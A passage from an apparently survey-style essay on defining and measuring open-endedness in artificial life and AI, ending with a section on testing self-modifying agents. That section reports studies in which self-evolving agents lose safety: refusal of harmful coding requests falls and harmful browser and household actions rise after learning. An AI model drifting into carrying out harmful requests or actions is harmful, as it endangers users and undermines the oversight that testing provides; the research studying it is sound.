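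Kumar and colleagues applied their measure to a family of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that are either alive or dead. A rule determines a cell's next state based on its current state and its number of living neighbours (zero to eight). There are 18 combinations, each with two possible outcomes, which gives 2^18 = 262,144 rules. They scored all of these rules, and Conway's Game of Life, the best-known member of the family, ranked in the top 5%. This is a reasonable but undemanding check on the measure, because the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

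Kumar and colleagues did not search for open-endedness in Lenia, a version of the Game of Life with continuous space and time, because preliminary trials suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there, but they did use CLIP to find a varied set of Lenia patterns. When they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, another image model, the variety looked slightly less like what a person would pick out, and when they compared pixels directly, the match looked much worse. The choice of observer therefore affects what a search finds, although they judged these differences by eye.

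The ASAL score covers only part of Hughes and colleagues' definition. It measures how far a frame is from earlier frames, not how predictable it was, and it doesn't measure learnability. A slide show of unrelated photographs would score well, although it is much like the television with the changing channels. CLIP also stays fixed throughout, whereas the observer in the definition learns from what she sees.

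A fixed image model also limits how much novelty the score can measure. Each v has a fixed number of entries and a length of 1, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere. Only a finite number of points fit on that surface if all of them must stay at least a given distance apart. The score can therefore exceed 0.05, or any other positive level, only a finite number of times, even in an endless run. With hundreds of entries, the limit is far beyond any practical experiment, but in principle every simulation must plateau on this measure, even if it keeps producing new things.

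ASAL can also search for simulations whose images match a written description. Baid and colleagues added a second model, Google's Gemma-3, to write new descriptions, and tested the resulting system, ASAL++, in Lenia. Gemma-3 takes a video of the current simulation and generates a short description of what should evolve next. The program then searches for Lenia settings that produce images matching that description, and the cycle repeats for eight rounds. In one version the target is only the latest description, while in the other it is the whole sequence so far. Baid and colleagues started each version from nine descriptions, including "a caterpillar" and "a pepperoni pizza".

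| Version | Average score | Average change from first simulation to last | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest description only | 0.052 | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 7 of 9 |
| Whole sequence | 0.049 | 0.002 ± 0.004 | 5 of 9 |

The whole-sequence version made no measurable difference. The gain in the other version is about a sixth of the average score, and Baid and colleagues regard it as real because it is more than two standard errors above zero. But there were only nine runs, and the evidence is borderline: a t-test on the published differences gives a p-value of about 0.054. The score also compares frames within a single simulation, so it doesn't measure this version's clearest effect, which was that successive simulations looked very different from one another. Baid and colleagues judged that by looking at the images.

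Both models had limitations. Gemma-3 tended to use biological language, and followed the pizza with "pulsating bioluminescence". In the whole-sequence version it sometimes repeated itself. After starting from "a flower", it used the word "fragment" in the last four rounds. CLIP processes one frame at a time, so it can miss a new kind of movement if the individual frames resemble earlier ones.

### Language models that judge what is interesting

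A learner with unlimited tasks to choose from can waste time on trivial ones. It might collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and make measurable progress each time. Researchers have tried to exclude such tasks with formulas for novelty or curiosity, but programs tend to find ways to score well without doing anything worthwhile. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It proposes using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since the model has been trained on a great deal of what people have written about things that interest or bore them.

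OMNI first gives each task a weight according to how quickly the agent's success rate on it is changing. A language model is then told which tasks the agent already does well and labels the others interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Suppose that "collect seven wood" has a weight of 0.4 and "make a stone pickaxe" has 0.2. Without the labels, the agent would practise collecting wood two-thirds of the time. If the language model labels collecting wood boring, its weight falls to 0.0004, and the agent practises making the pickaxe 99.8% of the time.

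Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. They used 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring tasks that repeated the interesting ones in larger numbers, and 1,023 that were too hard to complete. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
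|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the judge's labels | 82 | 14 |

These are medians of ten runs. The agent with the judge also learned more of the boring tasks (68 compared with 46, found by subtracting the medians), probably because an agent that can make one pickaxe can also make several. The agent with the judge did almost as well as one whose tasks came with the correct labels.

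However, the labels were correct by the standard of Zhang and colleagues, who had decided which tasks were interesting, and repetition is easy to spot. They obtained similar results when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. The experiments are good evidence that a language model can filter out obvious repetition, but they do not test whether it would recognise a valuable task that nobody had listed.

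*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model proposes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and a second model call writes the program for it, including the scene's physics and the reward. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive, and a judge decides whether the new one is interestingly different. If not, the system discards it before training. The archive keeps failed tasks as well as solved ones, to give the model examples of what is still too hard.

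The judge compares a task with only a few others because the whole archive may not fit into a model's input. Faldor and colleagues also argue that judging an idea is often easier than having one. That is plausible for recognising a near-copy, but less so for recognising a stepping stone, whose value may not be visible yet. The system never trains an agent on a rejected task, so nobody would find out what that task might have led to.

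The judge can also make the opposite error and overrate a task, as SIMA 2's scorer could. A long search tends to find the tasks that the judge overrates, such as a dull task with an exciting description. Goodhart's law applies to a language model's opinion as much as to a formula. Hughes and colleagues call a judge that guides a system from within a proxy observer, to distinguish it from the external observer in their definition. When the judge has chosen the tasks, its approval is weak evidence that they are new. A better check would have people, or a model that had no part in the search, assess a sample that includes rejected tasks.

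### Information that leads to reward

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to Hughes and colleagues that even a perfect judge of novelty and learnability might not detect whether a system is getting better at anything. An agent could produce strategies that are always new and learnable without acquiring any information that improves its performance. The random walk is an extreme case, since the observer keeps receiving information that is useful only for predicting the walk.

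Their alternative measures how much an agent needs to know. They work with bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The agent does not know the average reward of each action and has to learn from experience. Zhu and Van Roy define the bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ as the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to achieve it:

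B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's action. I(θ; A) is their mutual information, which measures how closely the choice of action depends on the facts. If the agent ignores the facts, the mutual information is zero. Zhu and Van Roy measure the bit-equivalent in nats, despite its name. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

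Suppose one of eight closed boxes contains a prize worth 1 and the others are empty. An agent that picks one box at random has an expected reward of 1/8. To do better, it needs information about where the prize is.

| Expected prize | Least information needed, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.08 |

The last figure is ln 8, or three bits, enough to identify one box out of eight. No bandit with eight actions can have a higher bit-equivalent, whatever its rewards are, because mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about which action the agent will take, and with eight actions this is at most ln 8. The agent may learn far more about its environment. If each box held a different sum of money, specified to unlimited decimal places, opening one would reveal an infinite amount of information, but the agent could use it only to choose among the same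 eight boxes.

Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over all rounds so far, grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds. An environment with eight boxes fails this test because the average can never exceed 2.08 nats. An infinite row of boxes also fails if their average contents are drawn independently from the same distribution. After T rounds the agent has opened at most T boxes, and naming the best of them takes at most ln T nats, which is only about 13.8 after a million rounds.

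### The insatiable bandit

To show that an environment can pass their test, Zhu and Van Roy constructed the "insatiable linear bandit". It is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% are positive. In each round, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus random noise.

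Turning on an untested switch lowers the agent's reward by 1 on average, so the agent can't expect to gain by turning on switches at random. If it knew the values of some switches, it could turn on only the positive ones and gain an average of about 0.083 per known switch, including those it left off. An expected reward of 10 would require knowing the values of about 120 switches.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information. The bit-equivalent of a reward of 10 is therefore at least 20 nats, and their upper bound puts it at no more than about 53. A reward of 20 needs at least 40 nats. There is no ceiling because the agent combines switches, whereas with the boxes it chooses only one. Each good switch adds to the reward from all the others, so the agent can always increase its reward by learning more.

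An agent can still fail to take advantage of this. A standard method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible value for every switch and acts as if these values were true. An agent using it here would guess that infinitely many untested switches were positive and try to turn them all on. An agent that only considers the first 100 switches avoids this, but its bit-equivalent cannot exceed 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats. The agent that succeeds considers more switches over time, on a schedule its designers set.

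An environment can be open-ended by this definition even if its rewards are bounded and the improvements soon become too small to matter. In a variant of the switch example, the reward lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the total value of the switches rises. An expected reward of 0.99 requires at least 7.8 nats of information and 0.999 requires at least 12.4, and the requirement grows without limit as the expected reward approaches 1.

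Like the random walk, the insatiable bandit shows what kind of system can satisfy a formal definition of open-endedness. Its agent repeats one task forever, finding out whether one more switch is worth turning on. No switch changes what another one does, so the agent's discoveries never give it access to a new kind of action. Taylor's objection that Hintze's grid lacked door-opening innovations applies here too. The definition ensures that learning remains useful, which it never is in the random walk, but it does not require the agent ever to learn a different kind of thing.

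The bandit definition is also narrower in scope than Hughes and colleagues' definition. Zhu and Van Roy classify environments, and call one open-ended if a suitable agent exists, even if a particular agent in it stops improving. So far their definition covers only bandits, in which an action affects the immediate reward but leaves the environment unchanged. That excludes a game in which the agent builds a shelter and later uses it, as well as POET, where the courses change as the walkers improve. Their proposed next step is to cover environments with changing states.

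For the bandits the definition covers, a mathematician who has the full rules can prove that the growth continues forever, which no experiment can show. Zhu and Van Roy did this for the switches. The proof requires knowing how the hidden values are distributed and exactly how they produce reward. Nobody has such a description of a software project or the natural world, so nobody can yet calculate a bit-equivalent for either.

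## Does predictability show that a model is too simple?

A researcher who can predict what an artificial world will do next is likely to conclude that the world is too simple. This conclusion may rest on a claim about the world, that it cannot keep growing more complex if anyone can predict its course. It may instead rest on a claim about the observer, that she has seen nothing new if her original description still covers everything that happens.

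A system can be predictable without being simple. If someone reran Tierra with the same ancestor and the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers, the same parasites would evolve again. She could predict every step from her record of the earlier run, although the programs would be no simpler than before. With a coin, by contrast, she can be surprised by every toss without ever having to change her description of the coin.

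### When an observer needs a new description

The claim about description comes from work by Peter Cariani, who also classified devices by which of their parts can change. In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, Channon and Damper (2000) explain that he distinguished three meanings of "emergence". Computational emergence is the appearance of a global pattern, such as a flock, from local rules. Thermodynamic emergence is the appearance of order from noise, as in theories of the origin of life. Emergence relative to a model occurs when an observer has to change her model of a system to keep up with its behaviour.

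Suppose simulated animals evolve to move in flocks. The flock is emergent in the computational sense because it results from many local decisions. It is also emergent relative to a model because the system had never behaved that way before. If a programmer had instead given the animals well-known flocking rules, they would still form a flock, but nobody would need a new model.

Channon and Damper also describe a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman. Simulated individuals lived on a grid with two farms that had summer at different times. A farm produced less food if individuals had eaten too much or too little there in the previous season. Some individuals evolved into farmers, who stayed at one farm, and others into nomads, who travelled round the grid and reached each farm in its summer. When the researchers separated the two groups, the farmers survived without the nomads, but the nomads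 needed the farmers to keep the farms from being neglected.

Nobody had put farmers or nomads into the program. A complete record of positions and food would still describe every move, but an observer needs the words "farmer" and "nomad" to explain why the populations rise and fall. Whether the old description is enough therefore depends on what she wants to use it for.

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, turned this idea into a scheme. A model contains certain kinds of thing and certain variables. A meta-model is the set of concepts in which someone writes models, much like the key to a map. The scheme has three kinds of novelty:

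- Variation stays within the model. For example, a finch's beak grows larger, and the model already has a variable for beak size.
- Innovation changes the model but not its concepts. For example, a new species joins an ecosystem, so the researcher adds it to her list of species.
- Emergence changes the concepts themselves. For example, single cells form the first multicellular body, and a model written only in terms of single cells has no way to describe one.

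Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. Variation alone does not count, because any machine with moving parts has it. A new level of organisation counts as emergence only the first time it appears, so after the first multicellular body, a second kind of body is an innovation.

The same event can fall into a different class when the model changes. If a species dies out, a researcher may set its population to zero, which is variation, or remove it from the model, which is innovation. Banzhaf and colleagues also give the example of a storm, which a meteorologist sees as a pattern in the air. Once the storm meets the legal definition of a hurricane, it gets a name and a government releases money for reconstruction. That money may pay for dykes and canals that change the coast, so the storm's legal status leads to effects that the wind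 alone would not have had.

An observer who records the position of every particle may never need a new concept, while one who starts with a poor model will need new ones all the time. The claim that an observer has seen nothing new if her description always suffices is therefore close to a definition. It is true relative to her description, but it does not by itself show how far the world can grow.

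### Can a fixed measure detect open-endedness?

Susan Stepney, who contributed to the scheme, and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that any fixed measure can detect open-endedness. According to Channon and colleagues, the two argue that studying open-endedness will always require measures designed for the particular system.

The scheme suggests a reason for their doubt. A measure has to use particular concepts, and emergence is the kind of event those concepts do not cover. David Ackley's objection that activity statistics can miss a major transition is one example. *Modelling and measuring open-endedness* (Stepney, 2021) goes further by applying a model of open-endedness to open-endedness itself, which expands the concept. If the concept can expand, a test designed for today's version may miss what researchers later include in it.

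Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham. They believe that researchers can and should quantify open-endedness, using an observer outside the system. The observer detects novelty when her prediction error rises, so she doesn't need a name for the new thing. If she has been predicting images of a pond, her error may rise when cells first clump together, even if she has no concept of a body.

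However, she has to choose her measure of error in advance. She will miss the clumping if she compares only the number of cells of each type, whereas comparing every pixel will register both the clumping and ripples on the water. A fixed measure can show her that something unexpected has happened, but she may need a new one to find out whether it matters. The two positions can therefore both be right, since Hughes and colleagues offer a general way to detect the unexpected, while Stepney and Hickinbotham are concerned with recognising what has been detected.

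An accurate forecast may also reflect the observer's knowledge. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in aircraft designs that surprise and instruct a student of aerospace engineering. The designs are the same for both observers, so the alien's accurate predictions reflect its greater knowledge and don't show that the aircraft are simple.

### Undecidability and the growth of complexity

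Researchers can avoid depending on one observer's knowledge by asking what any possible program could predict. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the correct answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is determining whether a given program will ever stop. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) argues that a system whose complexity grows in a stable way must be undecidable in one particular respect.

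Their argument depends on how they measure complexity. A common measure is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. By that measure, random strings are the most complex, and a program that only counts up from 1 would be open-ended, since larger numbers tend to need longer descriptions.

Some measures of complexity give random strings low scores. One of these, sophistication, splits a string's shortest description into a program that captures the string's structure and an input that supplies the rest. It counts only the length of the program. A million random bits need a very short program, "print the input", and a million-bit input. A million zeros need only a short program and a short input. Both strings have low sophistication because their programs are short.

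Hernández-Orozco and colleagues define strong open-ended evolution as complexity that rises without limit and never falls back far. They consider deterministic systems that follow a fixed, computable rule and never repeat a state. Such a system counts as adapted at a given moment if a short program can turn its state into a description of its environment. The environment may change, and the system may be adapted at some times and not at others.

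Leaving out the technical details, their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some program can list all the times at which the system is adapted.
2. Anyone could then specify the adapted state number i by giving that program, the system's rule and starting state, and the number i.
3. Everything except i has a fixed length, say 5,000 bits in total.
4. Most large numbers have no pattern, so i usually counts as input, not as structure.
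5. At infinitely many values of i, the sophistication of the state is therefore at most about 5,000 bits, plus a term that grows extremely slowly.
6. The complexity keeps falling back to a low level, so the system does not have strong open-ended evolution.

It follows that if a system has strong open-ended evolution, no program can list its adapted times. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues add that no program can list any infinite subset of them.

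Anyone can calculate each of the system's states in turn by running it, so the result does not mean that the next state is unpredictable. The same reasoning applies to any ordinary program. Running the program lists all its states, so its complete run cannot have strong open-ended evolution either. Growth of this kind is possible only in a selection of states that no program can pick out.

The theorem's implications are limited in several other ways. It makes undecidability a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. It also assumes infinitely many possible states, whereas a real computer has finite memory and, without outside input, must eventually repeat itself. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved the result for sophistication and two related measures, and only conjecture that it holds for others. They acknowledge that a known algorithm for generating strings that take a long time to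 compute may be a counterexample.

Their example of strong open-ended evolution comes from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which mutating programs compete to name ever larger numbers. No computer can run this model, because running it would require solving the halting problem. They have given no example of an ordinary program with strong open-ended evolution.

The theorem gives some support to the claim that a predictable world cannot keep growing. But it is about growth that continues forever and forecasts that never fail. If a researcher correctly predicts 10,000 steps of a simulation, the theorem does not imply that the simulation has reached its limit or soon will.

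### An experiment with random Boolean networks

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of such a link in finite systems. A random Boolean network consists of nodes that are either on or off, each with a fixed table that determines its next state from the states of a few other nodes. Biologists use these networks as simplified models of how genes switch one another on and off.

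A network of 100 nodes has 2^100 possible states. If it follows fixed rules without chance, it must eventually enter a loop of states and stay there. López-Díaz and colleagues wanted a score that would be low for a network stuck in one loop, low for pure noise, and higher for a network that keeps settling into new loops. Their measure is

Ω = (1 / T²) × the sum of dⱼ × kⱼ

Here T is the number of steps in the run, dⱼ is the number of steps the network spends in loop j, and kⱼ is the number of different states in that loop. In a run of 1,000 steps, a network that stays in one loop of 10 states scores 0.01. A network that spends 50 steps in each of 20 loops, each with 40 states, scores 0.04. Noise that never settles into a loop scores 0.

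The researchers simulated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each level of connectivity, with an average of 1.1 to 4.5 inputs per node, for a million steps. Ordinary networks scored close to zero throughout. They then changed how the networks worked:

- Random switching between several complete sets of tables gave the highest scores when the nodes had few connections and all updated together.
- Gates whose effect depended on the surrounding nodes did best when there were many connections.
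- Random changes to individual table entries gave poor results.

In networks with uneven wiring and a random order of updates, the advantage of switching between sets of tables disappeared.

López-Díaz and colleagues say their results support the view that "undecidability-adjacent" mechanisms make sustained novelty possible. The evidence for this is weak. All of their mechanisms add chance to the network, and adding chance to a finite network does not make it undecidable. An ordinary network eventually ends up in a single loop, so its score on their measure is bound to approach zero in a long enough run. The researchers also picked the best settings for each new mechanism, while the ordinary networks had no such settings to adjust.

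A high score doesn't show that a system is unpredictable either. In a run of 1,000 steps, one loop of 500 states scores 0.5, far more than the 20 shorter loops, although an observer who has seen the loop once can predict the rest of the run. When López-Díaz and colleagues applied the measure to simple cellular automata, rules 90 and 150, which turn a cell on if an odd number of certain nearby cells are on, had some of the highest scores. They scored well because their patterns can return exactly after a long time. López-Díaz and colleagues warn against using the score alone to decide whether a system is open-ended.

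### Unpredictable but simple

Even if predictable worlds were too simple, unpredictable ones would not necessarily be rich. Nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy, but a single number, the probability of heads, describes the whole process.

Unpredictability does not even require chance. The logistic map is a rule for turning one number between 0 and 1 into the next. In the version with its parameter r set to 4, the rule is

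next x = 4x(1 − x)

The following table compares two runs whose starting values differ by 0.0001.

| Step | Run starting at 0.3000 | Run starting at 0.3001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 | 0.9536 |

The difference doubles at each step on average, although it grows faster at some steps and shrinks at others. Doubling 0.0001 thirteen times gives about 0.82, which is most of the available range. A forecaster who knows the starting value to within 0.0001 therefore knows almost nothing useful about the value after roughly 13 steps. To forecast another 13 steps, she would need to measure the starting value about 8,000 times more precisely.

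The logistic map is chaotic, which is different from being undecidable. Someone who knows its exact starting value can calculate any later value. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues study questions that no program can answer, even with complete information about the rule and the starting state.

The map is also statistically predictable. For almost any starting value, about half of all later values lie below 0.5, and about a third lie below 0.25. An observer can therefore predict the proportions very well even if she is hopeless at predicting individual values. However long she watches, she will see only numbers between 0 and 1, so in the scheme from Banzhaf and colleagues, the map produces only variation.

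### Scoring cellular automata by compression and prediction

In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019) measured where interesting behaviour lies between order and disorder. They began with the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran each rule for 512 steps from a single live cell and compressed the final row with Zlib, which Arend Hintze also used on his genomes.

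The compressed lengths fell into groups that matched a well-known classification by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Rules that settle into a uniform state or a repeating pattern had the shortest lengths, and disordered rules had the longest. The interesting automata fell in between. Their rules produce complex local structures, some of which move across the grid.

A middling compressed length is still ambiguous, because it may come from interesting structures or from a patch of disorder that has not yet filled the grid. Cisneros and colleagues therefore looked for structures that last. They compressed two states from different times, first separately and then together, and divided the sum of the separate sizes by the joint size. If each state takes 100 bytes alone and the pair takes 150, the score is 200 / 150, or about 1.33. If the states share no patterns, the score is about 1. Rules that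 copy every state unchanged or shift it sideways scored highly on this measure, so the researchers also had to require some growth in complexity.

Compression programs of this kind read data as a single line, which makes them poor at finding patterns in a two-dimensional grid. For these grids, Cisneros and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each cell from the cells around it. They trained it on the grid at one moment and tested it on the same grid some steps later. The score is

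μ = error at the time of training / error at the later time

For example, an error that rises from 0.30 to 0.40 gives a score of 0.75, and one that rises from 0.30 to 0.90 gives 0.33. A low score means that the network learned patterns that did not last, often because disorder was spreading, while a high score means that what it learned still applied later.

To test the score, the researchers looked at 500 random rules with three cell states and labelled 46 as interesting because they produced visible non-trivial structures. With one of the best settings, the ten highest-scoring rules were all among the 46, and the top 100 included 41 of them. Among runs that did not freeze, Conway's Game of Life also ranked in the top 1% of a separate sample of random rules.

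In another test, the researchers used each measure to classify rules as interesting or not.

| Method | Rules classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Calling every rule uninteresting | 90.0% |
| Compressed length | 91.3% |
| Prediction from a table of observed neighbourhoods | 92.6% |
| Prediction by a neural network | 95.3% |

The test used 30% of the rules, or 150, so the neural network classified about eight more correctly than someone who called them all uninteresting. That gain is modest, but the ranking is more impressive and would save a person a lot of time searching through thousands of rules. Both tests measure agreement with the researchers' judgement of what looks interesting, but they do not show that the chosen automata would keep producing new structures.

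The experiments also suggest that disorder is easy to produce. When Cisneros and colleagues chose every entry of a two-dimensional rule independently at random, more than 99% of the automata were completely disordered. They had to favour some cell states over others to get interesting rules about 10% of the time. Unpredictability is therefore poor evidence of richness, because almost any random rule produces it.

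How disordered a system seems may also depend partly on how someone observes it. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2022) shows a run of rule 18 that looks random. Filtering the same run reveals distinct regions whose boundaries move in a structured way. An observer without the right filter may overlook such a pattern and call the system unpredictable.

### Predictable progress with unpredictable products

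A forecast can also succeed for one property of a system and fail for another. In Enhanced POET, the number of new courses that walkers solved rose in an almost straight line for much of the run. Someone could have extended the line to estimate how many more they would solve in the next 1,000 rounds without being able to predict what any of those courses would look like.

Hughes and colleagues point out that each mutation in POET is small, so in the short term a course's shape is predictable from its ancestors. But small random changes add up, and after many generations a course may look very different from the first one in its line.

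The steadiness of the line is therefore not evidence of how simple or rich POET was. A researcher who calls a system predictable needs to specify whether she can predict the number of its products, their general kind, or their details.

### Are an algorithm's possibilities fixed in advance?

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that no algorithm can be truly open-ended, even if nobody can predict what it will do. An algorithm works on a fixed set of symbols by fixed rules, so its programmer has already settled everything it could do. They argue that organisms, by contrast, keep finding new uses for the things around them. Kauffman often gives the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or hold a door open. No one can list all its uses in advance, because a use depends on what somebody is trying to do and what else is nearby.

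One reply is that a possibility can be fixed at one level of description and new at another. Suppose a memory like Tierra's has 60,000 places and each holds one of 32 instructions. The number of possible contents is 32^60,000, or roughly 1 followed by 90,000 zeros. These include every parasite that could live in this memory, so in that sense its possibilities were fixed from the beginning. But the list has no label for "parasite", and Thomas Ray did not need the concept to build Tierra. Under the scheme from Banzhaf and colleagues, the parasites could still change an observer's model.

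The same reply applies to physical things. If the laws of physics are fixed, every arrangement of the atoms in a screwdriver and a tin of paint is also possible from the start. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that a use is more than an arrangement of atoms, because it depends on an organism's goals. Defenders of algorithms can then ask why a use inside a program could not also depend on a simulated organism's goals. A parasite in Tierra did use its host's copying routine in a way that Ray had not written into the rules.

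Another reply is that even if a system's rules are fixed, people may not be able to work out their consequences. Banzhaf and colleagues note that for some sets, a program can list the members one by one, but no program can decide for every candidate whether it belongs. For example, a program can run all other programs in parallel and list each one that stops, but no program can determine for every program whether it will stop. An algorithm can therefore produce more surprises than the phrase "fixed in advance" suggests, at least if it has unlimited time and memory.

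An algorithm may also be connected to something its programmer did not write. The search that produced the evolved radio followed fixed rules, but it tested its circuits in a real room. The argument from fixed possibilities is therefore strongest for a closed simulation and weaker for a program that can act on the physical world and observe the results.

Finite size remains a serious limit. Suppose each object consists of ten objects from the level below, starting with basic parts. An object six levels above the basic parts then contains a million of them. A computer with room for 60 million basic parts could hold at most 60 such objects. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that selection works poorly in a population this small, because chance has more influence on which individuals survive. One level higher, the computer could hold only six objects.

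Programmers can save space by writing some of the higher levels into the rules, for example by making whole organisms the basic parts. These shortcuts, as Banzhaf and colleagues call them, make large simulations possible, but a level that the programmer has supplied can no longer emerge.

Banzhaf and colleagues conjecture that no finite discrete system can be open-ended forever. But the Earth is finite too, and we can say only that life has been open-ended so far. They therefore call a system "effectively open-ended" if it still has enough room for further innovation or emergence. A computer and a biosphere both have limited room, though they differ greatly in size and perhaps in how richly their parts interact.

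Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman still identify a real weakness of many artificial worlds. A screwdriver can open a tin because it has a shape, a hardness and a weight that nobody needs for turning screws. A simulated screwdriver has only the properties that its programmer, or the physics in the program, gives it, like the turning instructions in Hintze's grid. This is a reason to build worlds whose parts can affect one another in more ways, but it does not prove that every algorithm must fail.

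### What a forecast can show

The most useful prediction for judging a system's limits is about the range of things it can make. For example, anyone who saw the original POET's short list of obstacles could have predicted that no course would ever include a moving bridge, even without knowing which course would come next. That prediction would have been good evidence of the limit the system eventually reached.

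A researcher learns little about a system's limits by running a copy of it to predict its next step, or by extending a straight line on a graph. She has stronger evidence of those limits if she can describe what the system will produce over a long future run without running it, in enough detail that any new kind of thing would show up in the description. Even then, she has shown only that the system will produce little that is new at that level of description.

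A failed forecast is even weaker evidence, because noise, chaos, poor measurements or an observer's ignorance can cause one. To argue from a failed forecast that a system has grown, a researcher would have to rule out these causes and identify something the system can do now that it could not before.

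## Testing a system that keeps changing after the test

A test result applies to one version of a system. The version of a car or a fixed language model that is sold can be the same one that passed the test. A self-growing system rewrites its tools, adds to its memory or retrains its network while people are using it, so before long they are using a version that nobody has tested.

Suppose an assistant has passed a test of some property, such as never deleting a file without asking, and each self-modification has an independent 3% chance of breaking that property. The chance that it has broken at least once after 30 modifications is

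1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 0.60

The chance passes 50% at the 23rd modification and reaches 95% by the 100th.

A later modification may also repair the damage. If each modification has a 10% chance of restoring a broken property, the chance that the property is broken after 30 modifications is about 23%, and it stays near that level afterward. Treating the modifications as independent is also a simplification, because an agent that builds each tool on the last can carry one fault into many later versions.

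### What retesting catches and misses

The obvious remedy is to retest at intervals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) retested two language models as they trained on coding problems the models had generated themselves. The researchers gave them a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps over 200 steps of training. The share of safe responses gradually fell, which a single test at the start would have missed.

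They also studied a coding agent that stored strategies from earlier tasks. After three rounds, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful result rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so the size of the decline in safety depends on the measure.

Agents that learn only from harmless tasks can still become more likely to carry out harmful requests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4o as the model, such learning raised the share of harmful browser requests that succeeded from 37% to 51%. To test whether the longer input alone had weakened the model's caution, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The share was then 38%, so the content of the memory was the main cause of the rise. The memory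 contained plenty of advice on getting tasks done and little on when to refuse.

In household tests run every 20 steps, the rate of harmful actions rose early for all seven models and never returned to its starting level. Some earlier passes were misleading because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been unable to carry out the task. In 39% of the household cases where it went from safe to unsafe, the change happened mainly because experience had corrected the format of its output.

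Even with regular retesting, a system can break between tests. In the invented example, if the system is tested after every ten modifications, there is a 26% chance of at least one break between tests, and the faulty version may be in use until the next one. Tests can also miss rare failures. A test of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of missing a fault that appears in 1% of attempts.

More frequent or larger tests narrow these gaps, but they do not catch kinds of behaviour the tests never covered. If the assistant gains the ability to send messages, it could pass every test about deleting files and still send medical records to the wrong person. Somebody has to notice the new ability and write a test for it.

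A system that chooses its own tasks creates a further difficulty. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a robot may get a misleadingly high score by avoiding situations where it would fail. Evaluators would need to record what the robot attempts as well as how often it succeeds.

### Benchmarks for changing agents in 2026

Recent benchmarks compare a changing agent with an unchanging one. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) present EvoPathBench, in which agents trade in simulated markets. Each agent has five opportunities to update its stored notes or skills, while its language model stays fixed. The researchers freeze a copy of the agent before the first update and after each opportunity, then test all six copies on tasks the agent cannot learn from. They also test copies with the stored notes or skills switched off, to check whether they caused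 any improvement.

The benchmark measures whether a skill works on new tasks, whether it still works after the agent learns unrelated things, and whether the agent revises a rule that no longer holds. One method, SkillOpt, scored 0.76 above the unchanging agent on tasks similar to those it had learned from, but 0.27 below it when conditions changed further. After unrelated learning, SkillOpt's performance fell in 20.8% of cases and the unchanging agent's in 23.6%. But the average loss in those cases was 5.6 for SkillOpt and 3.1 for the unchanging agent, so counting only how often performance fell would have made SkillOpt look slightly safer. No method reliably revised outdated rules.

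*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measures safety in a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The agent first does ordinary tasks and can change its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switch off these changes and give it new tasks, all of which it could complete safely. An agent that has never changed attempts the same tasks.

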